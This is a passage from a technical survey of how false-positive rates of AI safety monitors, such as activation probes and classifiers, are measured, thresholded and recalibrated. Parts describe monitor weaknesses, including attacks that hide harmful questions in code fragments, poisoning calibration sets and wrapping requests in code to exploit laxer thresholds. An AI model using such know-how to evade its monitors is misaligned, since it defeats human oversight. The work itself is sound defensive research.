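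Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model is told it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models tested. This makes it less likely that such results depend on layout in the training data. But the test compared real users' chats with an honesty benchmark, so the two groups still differed in form.

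Researchers could test the two readings by running Nguyen and colleagues' probe, with its threshold unchanged, on Devbunova's rewritten requests. They would also need real benchmark questions rewritten as casual messages, which Devbunova's data lacks. If the probe responds to layout, the rewritten everyday requests should score high and the casual benchmark questions low. If it responds to purpose, rewriting should leave the scores roughly the same. A classifier trained on visible layout, such as lettered options and line breaks, would be a fairer baseline than a character count. Repeating the test on several models would show whether one model's result is typical.

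Even then, some cases would be hard to label. A request written as a four-option question looks like a test, and a person asked to guess would probably say it was one. Counting the false positives properly would require knowing who sent each prompt and why.

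## Measuring false-positive rates at deployment scale

To measure a false-positive rate on real traffic, an operator chooses what to count, draws a random sample, labels the inputs that raised an alert, and calculates the rate with a confidence interval, overall and for each important kind of input. The rates are so small that ordinary test sets can't measure them. If a monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000, a test with 200 harmless conversations will usually contain no false positives. In a larger test, a few mislabelled examples can outnumber the real false positives.

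### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever one alert counts against, such as a message, a conversation or an agent task. Suppose a coding agent completes 200 harmless tasks, which take 1,000 conversations with the model and 10,000 messages. The monitor raises an alert on 100 messages, which belong to 40 conversations and 25 tasks. (These numbers are invented.)

| Alarm unit | Harmless units | Units with at least one alert | False-positive rate |
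|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Agent task | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |

All three rates describe the same monitor, threshold and traffic. Converting one into another requires knowing how the alerts cluster within conversations, because chances to cross the threshold accumulate over a conversation but are rarely independent. The rate per conversation would have been 10% if each of the 100 alerts had come from a different conversation, but only 1% if ten conversations had produced them all.

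The right unit for a false-positive rate depends on what an alert does. If an alert withholds a single answer, the operator should count messages. If it sends a conversation to a reviewer, the conversation is the better unit, because the reviewer reads it once however many of its messages crossed the threshold. If it stops an agent, the better unit is the task, because the stop disrupts the whole task.

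Counting the wrong unit also makes a sample look larger than it is. Twenty messages about the same bug in the same file are not twenty independent tests. If alerts within a conversation of m messages have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 4.8, so 48,000 messages estimate the false-positive rate about as precisely as 10,000 independent ones. An operator can avoid most of this problem by sampling whole conversations or users and counting each one once.

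### Labelling the alerts

The operator doesn't have to label the whole sample. The monitor scores every input anyway, and every false positive is an input that raised an alert, so reviewers only need to read the alerts. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the total number of inputs is close enough to the number of harmless ones, which gives

false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × share of alerts that are wrong

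Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 2 million conversations, or 0.05%. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen alerts and judge 160 of them harmless. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.05% × 0.8 = 0.04%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.036% to 0.044%, allowing for chance in both the number of alerts and which ones reviewers read. Two hundred labels are therefore enough for a fairly precise estimate, but they don't measure how many harmful conversations the monitor missed.

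Labelling a complete random sample takes much more work, but it also measures how many real cases the monitor catches. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues did this in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), using real conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. Their monitor was a language model that reads the text rather than activations, but the false-positive rate is calculated the same way. They drew 600 conversations at random, and clinicians labelled them without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Six conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The monitor flagged all six, along with 5 of the other 594, for a false-positive rate of 0.84%. Because there were only five false positives, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3% to 1.9%.

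Hiding the verdicts matters because a reviewer who knows a conversation raised an alert may look harder for problems in it. An operator can get the same protection by mixing unflagged conversations into the review queue.

### How many cases a rate needs

Suppose a monitor raises no alerts on n independent harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

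(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 harmless cases without a single alert. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A monitor is likely to pass this test only if its true rate is well below 0.01%. At exactly 0.01%, a sample of 30,000 contains three false positives on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none.

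Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. To get within a fraction r of the true rate p, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

n = 1.96² · (1 − p) / (p · r²)

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within 10% of its value takes about 770,000 cases, which would contain some 384 false positives. The number of false positives determines the precision of the estimate. When the rate is low, a 10% margin always takes about 384 of them, so rarer errors take longer to collect.

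| What the operator wants to establish | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 1%, from a sample with no alerts | 300 |
| Rate below 0.1%, from a sample with no alerts | 3,000 |
| Rate below 0.01%, from a sample with no alerts | 30,000 |
| A true rate of 0.05%, to within half its value | 31,000 |
| A true rate of 0.05%, to within a quarter | 123,000 |
| A true rate of 0.05%, to within a tenth | 770,000 |

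The textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are few false positives. With none, it gives a rate of zero and a margin of zero. Tuzhykov used Wilson intervals, which are more reliable at small counts. The text-moderation service in that study flagged none of 47 harmless messages in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to 7.6%, so it is compatible with a false alert on about one message in 13.

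### Breaking the rate down by kind of input

An overall rate can hide a group of users who get most of the false alerts, so the operator also needs separate rates for different languages, lengths and subjects, each measured on its own sample. Ten languages and four bands of prompt length make 40 combinations. Bounding the rate at 0.01% in every combination takes 30,000 harmless cases each, or 1.2 million in total, even if the monitor raises no alerts.

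With 40 bounds, each at 95% confidence, a couple will probably be wrong by chance if the true rates are close to the limit. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the operator can divide the 5% error allowance by 40, which is called a Bonferroni correction. This changes the rule from 3/n to about 6.7/n and raises the total to 2.7 million cases. *Telling FIBS* applies the same correction when checking its labels, to have 95% confidence that no more than 5% are wrong in any of 29 groups of data. With no errors found, a group would need 59 checks without the correction and 125 with it.

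Random sampling makes rare groups very expensive. If one conversation in 10,000 is in Swahili and also very long, a random sample has to include 300 million conversations to contain 30,000 of these. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number of cases from each. The overall rate is then

P = Σ Wₖ · Pₖ

where Wₖ is group k's share of harmless traffic and Pₖ is its false-positive rate. The shares matter because the sample deliberately contains too many cases from the rare groups.

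Stratified sampling can make the overall estimate more precise too. Suppose long prompts make up 2% of harmless traffic and have a false-positive rate of 5%, while all other prompts have a rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is about 0.12%, and most of it comes from the long prompts. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would include only about 2,000 long ones. If the operator instead samples 24,000 long prompts and 76,000 others, the estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of about 360,000. The best split depends on the false-positive rate in each group, so the operator needs a small pilot sample or a reasonable guess to choose it.

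A monitor that already runs on all the traffic produces many scored cases, but few of them are labelled. The operator can stratify the alerts for labelling, for example by taking 100 from each language instead of 1,000 at random, of which 900 might be in English.

Tuzhykov's results show why the weights are necessary. The moderation service flagged 5.8% of harmless messages made by lightly editing a harmful one, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of 358 others. The overall rate of 1.6% therefore depends on how many messages of each kind the test set contains. For a platform where most messages are everyday chat, the most relevant result is that the service flagged none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

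### Estimating the rate from unlabelled traffic

Companies often report only how much of their traffic a monitor flags. That flag rate, F, mixes correct and false alerts:

F = b·D + (1 − b)·P

where b is the base rate, D is the detection rate and P is the false-positive rate. In Stamatis and colleagues' random sample, the base rate was 1%, the detection rate 100% and the false-positive rate 0.84%, so the flag rate was 1% + 0.83% = 1.83%, or 11 conversations in 600.

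Subtracting P from both sides gives

F − P = b·(D − P)

If the monitor flags harmful inputs more often than harmless ones, the flag rate overestimates the false-positive rate by at most the base rate of harmful inputs. The two rates are close if harmful inputs are much rarer than alerts. In the Ash sample, the flag rate was more than twice the false-positive rate because harmful conversations were as common as false alerts.

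Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If it catches 80% of harmful requests (an invented figure), its false-positive rate depends only on the share of traffic that is harmful.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | False-positive rate if the flag rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% |
| 0.01% | 0.042% |
| 0.03% | 0.026% |
| 0.06% | 0.002% |

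The same ambiguity affects an earlier Anthropic system, which refused 0.38% of production traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes that figure as an increase in refusals on harmless queries. Both descriptions can be accurate only if attacks made up a negligible share of the refusals. That is plausible for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it can't be confirmed from the refusal rate alone.

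Labelling a sample of alerts separates false positives from true positives, provided the reviewers can recognise misuse. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question into fragments, hide them in functions scattered through a codebase, and tell the model to reassemble them. A reviewer who skims the code may see nothing wrong and record a false positive. The estimated false-positive rate would then be too high, and the operator might make the monitor less sensitive on code.

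Ordinary mistakes in labelling alerts have little effect on the measured false-positive rate. In the Ash study, two clinicians disagreed about 11 of the 343 conversations they both reviewed, or about 3%, and errors that frequent would change the rate by only a few per cent of its value.

Mistakes in a supposedly harmless test set are far more serious. If a share c of the set is really harmful, the apparent rate is

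(1 − c)·P + c·D

If a monitor has a true false-positive rate of 0.05% and detects 80% of harmful examples, one harmful example per thousand in a supposedly harmless test set raises the measured false-positive rate to 0.13%, more than twice the true rate. *Telling FIBS* uses a language model as a judge to estimate that 0.74% of its labels are wrong. That is good for a research dataset, but the same share of harmful examples in the test set would add about 0.6 percentage points to the measured rate, twelve times the true rate in this example.

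Some apparent false positives are harmful examples mislabeled as benign. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a review of eight of a detector's apparent false positives, chosen at random. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the detector had correctly flagged. Eight examples are too few to estimate how common such labeling errors are, but developers can catch them with little effort by reading every apparent false positive before counting it.

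Strict filtering of a test set can make the measured false-positive rate too low. He and colleagues kept only the chemistry chats that Claude Sonnet classified as harmless, then inspected them by hand. A probe may well misclassify the same harmless questions that Claude does, so removing them could lower the measured rate.

### Random traffic and hard negatives

Before launch, developers have to choose which harmless inputs to test a monitor on. Only random traffic can be used to estimate the false-positive rate an operator will see. Hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble attacks, produce false positives from a much smaller sample and help identify which users would get them. Cybersecurity experts picked and labelled the short hard negatives that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini.

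A false-positive rate on ordinary prompts can't be converted into a rate on hard negatives, or vice versa, because the ratio between them varies by probe. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 10.1% of hard negatives, a ratio of more than 30. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, the rates were 1.1% and 6.0%, a ratio of about 5. The attention probe looks better on ordinary prompts and worse on hard negatives, though the difference on hard negatives is only 15 versus 9 false positives out of 149 prompts and could be chance.

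Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, included harmless prompts from OR-Bench, many of which sound dangerous, and expected much higher false-positive rates on them than on typical conversations. Easy test sets instead give rates that are too low. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, gives an average false-positive rate of 0.01% for an activation probe that reads a model's answers. The average weights five datasets equally, and the probe flagged nothing on the three that consist of maths problems and programming exercises. On Dolly, the collection of general instructions, it flagged 0.07% of answers and 0.25% of questions. The probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested gave real users' prompts higher scores than Dolly prompts, so the false-positive rate in deployment might be higher than even the Dolly figures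 suggest. *SingProbe Technical Report* calls its rates "apparent" because nobody had fully checked the datasets for unsafe content.

Public collections of real chats are a better substitute for production traffic, but not an exact one. Cunningham and colleagues set two text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, and one was nearly twice the other even though the two had been equal on WildChat. Part of that difference may have come from the traffic, since the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

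The most informative hard negatives differ from an attack only in the harmful part. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built such examples in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* using AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent uses banking, office, Slack and travel-booking tools. Attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and messages that the agent reads. Researchers usually test a probe by comparing the moment just after the agent reads such an instruction with other moments in the same attacked runs. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on this test. But a simple classifier with no access to the model reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

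Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injected text. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins (the median across six models). They also flagged 98% of harmless notices with the same formatting as the attack, and 90% of ordinary instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. These rates don't estimate false positives on normal traffic, because the twins aren't a random sample and an operator who wanted a low false-positive rate wouldn't choose the default threshold. But they reveal an error that the usual test can't detect, because its training and test data contain the same accidental differences between attacks and harmless moments.

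### Comparing monitors at low false-positive rates

The AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. The range below 1% therefore contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that detects nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 5% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95.

Reporting detection at one low false-positive rate, such as 1%, is closer to what an operator needs. But with 200 harmless test cases, only two lie above the threshold, and replacing either of them can change the detection rate a good deal. For this reason Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred log-space AUROC, which He and colleagues later adopted. It is an average of the detection rate on a logarithmic scale:

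(1/ln 100) · ∫ D(P)/P dP, from P = 0.001 to 0.1

where D(P) is the detection rate at false-positive rate P. Half of the weight falls between 0.1% and 1%. In the earlier example, where harmful inputs score three standard deviations above harmless ones on average, the ordinary AUROC is 0.98, but the detection rate falls to 46% at a 0.1% false-positive rate and the log-space AUROC is about 0.74. Guessing scores 0.02 on this measure, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary one.

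The logarithmic version still needs enough harmless examples. Each harmless set in He and colleagues' chemistry tests had fewer than 1,000, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one false positive. The lowest part of the range therefore depends on the highest-scoring harmless example in each set. Their smallest set had 50 examples, so one false positive gives a rate of 2%.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can be less useful. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate, the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't reliable, though, because a version aimed at 5% lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

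### Fixing the threshold in advance

He et al. chose their thresholds using the test examples, so their false-positive rate was guaranteed to match the target. But an operator has to fix the threshold before the traffic arrives. Gao tested how well this works in four settings by choosing thresholds on one group of harmless cases and measuring the results on another.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Harmless cases for setting the threshold |
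|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes (McKenzie and colleagues' data) | Input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a hidden instruction it has just read | Task and attack, tried ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task | Task template | 23 |

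Gao wanted 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate was within the limit, which sets a minimum sample size. The strictest threshold a sample can support is its highest score. For a 5% limit, that threshold is too low if all m harmless scores fall in the bottom 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. Keeping this probability to 5% takes at least 59 cases (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). A 10% limit takes at least 29. With more cases, the threshold can move down to the r-th highest score, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. For LASR, with 372 cases, Gao could use the 12th highest score for the 5% limit.

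ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless cases. A threshold set at the highest of their scores would have an 8.9% chance of letting the true false-positive rate exceed even a 10% limit. That is more risk than Gao's procedure allows, so it set no threshold. The monitor's false-positive rate was zero only because it raised no alerts at all.

Gao compared monitors that read visible information such as the text, monitors that read activations, and combinations of the two. The combined monitors gave these results:

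| Setting | AUROC | False positives and detection, threshold for 5% | False positives and detection, threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64% | 2.3% and 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% and 72% | 9.1% and 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0% and 3% | 20.0% and 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, the thresholds kept false positives within the limits, and adding activations clearly improved detection. At the 5% threshold for Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised the detection rate from 38% to 64%.

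The gap between ranking and detection was widest on AgentDojo. The monitor mentioned earlier, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on this test but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. A case counts as harmful if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in at least one attempt. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC measures ranking of individual attempts, while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts each.

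Other monitors on AgentDojo raised too many false alerts. At the threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate, a monitor that read the last token's activation flagged 14 of 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alerts would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. The two groups involved different user tasks, which is probably enough to shift the scores. The monitor that read only visible information also reached 20.0%, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

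False positives also clustered by application. At the 5% threshold, the visible-information monitor's overall rate was 2.7%, but both of its false positives were in Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. There were too few cases per application to estimate Slack's rate reliably, but the result suggests that an overall rate may hide higher rates in some applications.

Counting ten attempts as one case is appropriate only for a system that retries its tasks, not for one that runs each task once. When Gao repeated the analysis with single attempts, only four of the ten sets had enough harmless cases to set a 5% threshold. At a 10% threshold, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which attempt Gao used.

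Gao's study has several limits, most of which are stated in the paper. The analyses of Models Under Pressure and LASR came after other results on the same benchmarks were known, and 207 of the 969 LASR test requests also appeared in the training data. With those requests excluded, the combined monitor still caught 71% at the 5% threshold. The AgentDojo test had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and covered only one model, one layer and one type of attack. None of the tests included attackers who adapt to the monitor or measured the cost of human review. The four settings also aren't a random sample of deployments, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

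The 59-case minimum protects against an unlucky sample but not against benign shift, because it assumes that future harmless cases come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.

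## Retraining and recalibrating the monitor

When benign shift raises the false-positive rate, developers can retrain the monitor or keep it and choose a new threshold. Retraining can change how the monitor ranks inputs, whereas a new threshold changes only how many of them trigger an alert. Raising the threshold to remove false positives therefore usually makes the monitor miss more of the inputs it should flag.

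### Adding examples from the target setting

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much a probe improves when it is trained on a few examples of the traffic it will monitor. They trained it on synthetic conversations, then for another 20 rounds on a small labelled sample from the dataset they would test it on. In their summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it rose above 0.97, higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter model prompted to classify the text. A probe trained first on the synthetic data also did better than one trained on the 256 examples alone.

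Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so the method can require labelling many more conversations than are added. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, an operator has to label about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 harmful ones. Labelling only the conversations that the monitor already flags is much quicker, but leaves out the harmful ones the monitor misses.

Harmless examples are easy to collect because nearly all traffic is harmless, but adding only harmless examples can make the probe miss attacks. If every Swahili example in the training data is harmless, the probe may learn to treat Swahili as a sign of safety, which would reduce detections of Swahili attacks as well as false positives. Adding translated attacks too reduces this risk. McKenzie and colleagues always added both classes in equal numbers, so their results don't show the effect of adding harmless examples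 alone.

Retraining can raise a monitor's AUROC but still make its old threshold unsuitable, because it can shift all the scores. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate and a 37% detection rate. Retraining then moves the means to 1 and 3.7, which raises the AUROC to 0.97. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings it back to 1%, with a detection rate of 64%.

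The same score can also mean different things in different settings. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes of a conversation, by an amount that varied between datasets and was particularly large on mental-health conversations.

Teams that retrain often can routinely set a new threshold with each release. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method for security detectors that uses harmless samples to map each score to a false-positive rate. Customers can then keep their settings when the detector changes. On one held-out dataset, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target for targets between 10% and 0.1%, so a 1% target gave at worst about 1.02%. At a target of 0.01%, the error was 7.2%. Berlin assumes that harmless inputs change slowly compared with attacks, so the method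 corrects for retraining but not for benign shift between releases.

### Setting the threshold again

Recalibration leaves the monitor alone and repeats the step that set its threshold. For a 1% target:

1. Collect harmless prompts from the traffic the monitor reads, say 1,000 of them.
2. Run them through the current model and score them with the current monitor.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that the ten highest raise an alert.

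This requires no harmful examples or training. Shire and Kim tested it on the nine combinations of model update and dataset in their first group, including the Mistral update that had raised the false-positive rate to 15%. The average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with 1,000 stored prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with 1,000 fresh prompts from the same source.

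Those figures are averages over many random splits of the data, whereas an operator sets the threshold once. A threshold set at the tenth-highest score from 1,000 prompts has an actual false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%.

Resetting the threshold can make the probe miss more harm, and how much more depends on whether the operator compares its detection rate with the rate before or after the model update. On one dataset, the Mistral update raised the detection rate from 39.6% to 79.1% but also raised false positives. Resetting the threshold then lowered detection to 35.1%. On the second Mistral dataset, detection also ended below its level before the update, at 62.6% compared with 71.3%. In the other seven combinations, it stayed close to that level or rose.

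#### Why the prompts must match the traffic

Stored prompts worked in this test because only the model had changed. In benign shift, the prompts change instead. If users start sending source code and the operator rescores last year's chat prompts with the same model, the scores and threshold will be the same as before. To recalibrate the monitor, the operator needs harmless prompts from current traffic.

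Tehabsim and colleagues use the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on a different harmless population. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives a small example from a probe for memorised text. The researchers set its threshold so that 10% of responses on the Pile, a large collection of general text, exceeded it. The rate held on other text from the Pile, but was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. (These aren't false-positive rates, because nobody labelled which text the model had memorised.)

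Someone also has to check that the new prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim tried to avoid this by using unlabelled traffic. They recorded the share that exceeded the old threshold before the update, then chose a new threshold that flagged the same share afterward. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both times, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to 20–23% on the seven updates they tested with their main dataset.

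Before the update, the monitor flagged about 1.4% of all traffic, of which roughly 1% was harmless and 0.4% harmful. If it still flags 1.4% when 5% of traffic is harmful, it can catch at most 28% of the harmful traffic. Adjusting the threshold to keep the flag rate constant on unlabelled traffic therefore makes the monitor less sensitive when attacks become more common.

A few harmful prompts in the calibration set can do even more damage if an attacker chooses them. Shire and Kim put the ten harmful prompts that the probe scored highest into a calibration set of 1,000. Those ten took up all the places above the threshold, so the threshold rose above the scores of all the harmless prompts, and the monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Accidental labelling errors also raise the threshold, but they do less damage because they don't all have the highest scores.

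#### When a new threshold is not enough

Sometimes no threshold gives both few false positives and useful detection. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Biswas tested a text-based detector of malicious instructions on documents that an AI system might read. The harmless documents scored so high that a 1% false-positive rate required a threshold at the top of the scale. At that threshold, the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks in one test and 99.3% in another. When this happens, an operator has to retrain the monitor, replace it or accept more false positives.

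Shire and Kim also tried adjusting the activations before the probe reads them. Their probe first standardises each entry by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed from training prompts, half of them harmful. Recomputing both numbers after the update on a similar mix brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Recomputing them on traffic that was 99% harmless gave 4.7 to 24.4 times the target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine combinations. The likely reason is that using mostly harmless traffic moves zero from the midpoint between harmful and harmless prompts to the typical harmless prompt, which raises harmless prompts' scores.

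Another method fitted a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. It preserved the AUROC but often missed the target false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5.

### Separate thresholds for separate slices

A single threshold can produce very different false-positive rates in different parts of the traffic. Operators can instead divide the traffic by language, prompt length or product (such as a coding tool or a general chat app) and set a threshold for each part.

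Suppose 90% of harmless traffic is chat and 10% is code. Harmless scores have a mean of 0 in chat and 1 in code, harmful scores have a mean of 3 in both, and all the standard deviations are 1. The operator has four obvious choices:

| Thresholds | Chat: false positives, detection | Code: false positives, detection | Overall false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1%, 75% | 9.2%, 75% | 1.8% |
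| 2.59 for both | 0.5%, 66% | 5.6%, 66% | 1% |
| 3.33 for both | 0.04%, 37% | 1%, 37% | 0.1% |
| 2.33 for chat, 3.33 for code | 1%, 75% | 1%, 37% | 1% |

Separate thresholds cut false positives in code from 9.2% to 1% without changing anything for chat users, but detection in code falls from 75% to 37%. Raising the common threshold until code meets the 1% limit would lose the same detections in code and also half of the detections in chat.

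The second and fourth rows have the same overall false-positive rate, so the choice between them depends on what share of harmful requests involve code. If a tenth do, separate thresholds catch 71% of all harmful requests and the common threshold catches 66%. If half do, separate thresholds catch only 56%. This share can rise after launch, because an attacker who discovers that the monitor is less sensitive to code can wrap a harmful request in code.

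Detection doesn't always fall this much. If code raised harmful scores by 1 as well, a threshold of 3.33 would catch 75% of harmful code requests, the same as in chat. Harmless examples are enough to set the threshold, but an operator needs harmful examples from each slice to measure what share of harmful requests it catches.

Splitting the traffic also splits the calibration data. A sample of 1,000 harmless prompts would include only about 100 involving code, so the code threshold would depend only on the highest score among them. Even if those 100 prompts are representative, there is a 5% chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 2.9%. Gao's stricter rule requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. For a 1% limit, that takes at least 299 harmless cases per slice, or about 12,000 for forty slices.

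With the minimum of 299 cases, the threshold must be set at the highest score, which gives an average false-positive rate of about 0.33%, well below the limit. In the chat example, that rate corresponds to a threshold of 2.71 and a detection rate of 61% instead of 75%. Larger samples recover most of that loss, so merging slices with similar scores is often better than dividing the traffic as finely as possible.

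One objection to raising the threshold for code or Swahili is that it is unfair to the people whom harmful requests in that slice would hurt, because they get weaker protection. If the monitor detects signs of suicidal thoughts, a higher threshold for Swahili reduces protection for the users writing in Swahili.

Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a common threshold is also uneven, since programmers get nine times as many false alerts as chat users in the first row of the table. The operator cannot equalise both kinds of error by adjusting thresholds, because harmful and harmless scores are three standard deviations apart in chat but only two in code. Any pair of thresholds with equal false-positive rates therefore gives lower detection in code.

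A common threshold isn't neutral, but that doesn't make 37% detection acceptable. Whether to raise the threshold should depend on whether false alerts or missed detections do more damage. False alerts that block a programmer's work every day are a much stronger reason to raise it than ones that only trigger an automatic second check. Operators who do raise it should publish detection rates by slice as well as false-positive rates. Of the remedies discussed here, only better training data for the weak slice can improve both rates.

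### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses the same harmless scores as ordinary recalibration but comes with a guarantee about the false-positive rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that screen emails. For a new input x with score s(x), they count how many of n harmless calibration scores are at least as high and compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

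The monitor raises an alert when p(x) is at most the target rate. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target, it alerts when nine or fewer of those prompts score at least as high as the new input. With fewer than 99 prompts, p(x) cannot be as low as 1%, so the monitor never alerts.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 harmless inputs is equally likely. The new input then has no greater chance than any other of being among the top ten in 1,000, so the probability of a false alert is at most 1%. The scores can have any distribution. The value p(x) describes how unusual the input's score is among harmless inputs, not the probability that the input is harmless.

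The 1% limit applies on average over possible calibration samples, so the false-positive rate with any one sample can exceed it. That is why conformal calibration needs only 99 cases for a 1% target while Gao's rule needs 299. When Bista and colleagues used 100 calibration emails, the false-positive rate of one classifier averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

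They compared conformal thresholds, set on 2,000 legitimate emails, with ordinary thresholds set on separate validation data. Both had a 1% target.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives, detection | Conformal threshold: false positives, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
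| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

GPT-4o's large loss comes from its coarse scores. It gave only ten different values, so the threshold could only move from one to the next, and the first value that met the target excluded nearly half of the unwanted emails. Activation probes usually produce much finer scores, and would probably behave more like BERT in this respect. All three classifiers read text, so the study doesn't test conformal calibration on activations.

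Benign shift breaks exchangeability, because new kinds of input no longer have the same chance of scoring high as the old ones. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, its false-positive rate was 2.1% at the 1% target. A weaker guarantee survives:

false-positive rate ≤ α + ε

where α is the target and ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new harmless distributions give to any one event. This is rarely tight enough to be useful. If normally distributed scores rise by half a standard deviation, ε is about 0.20, so the bound allows a rate of 21% at a 1% target. The actual rate would be 3.4%.

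The operator can sometimes restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration data. If very long prompts made up 1% of the calibration set but make up 10% of traffic, the operator gives each one ten times its original weight. This works only when the calibration set contains enough long prompts and the operator can estimate the weights.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried to estimate these weights by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones using their internal representations, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. For three of the four safety classifiers tested, it separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and the reweighting did almost nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped in the two cases where Leong tried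 it on these failures. But the new inputs in these tests were all harmful, so the improvement is little evidence about false positives.

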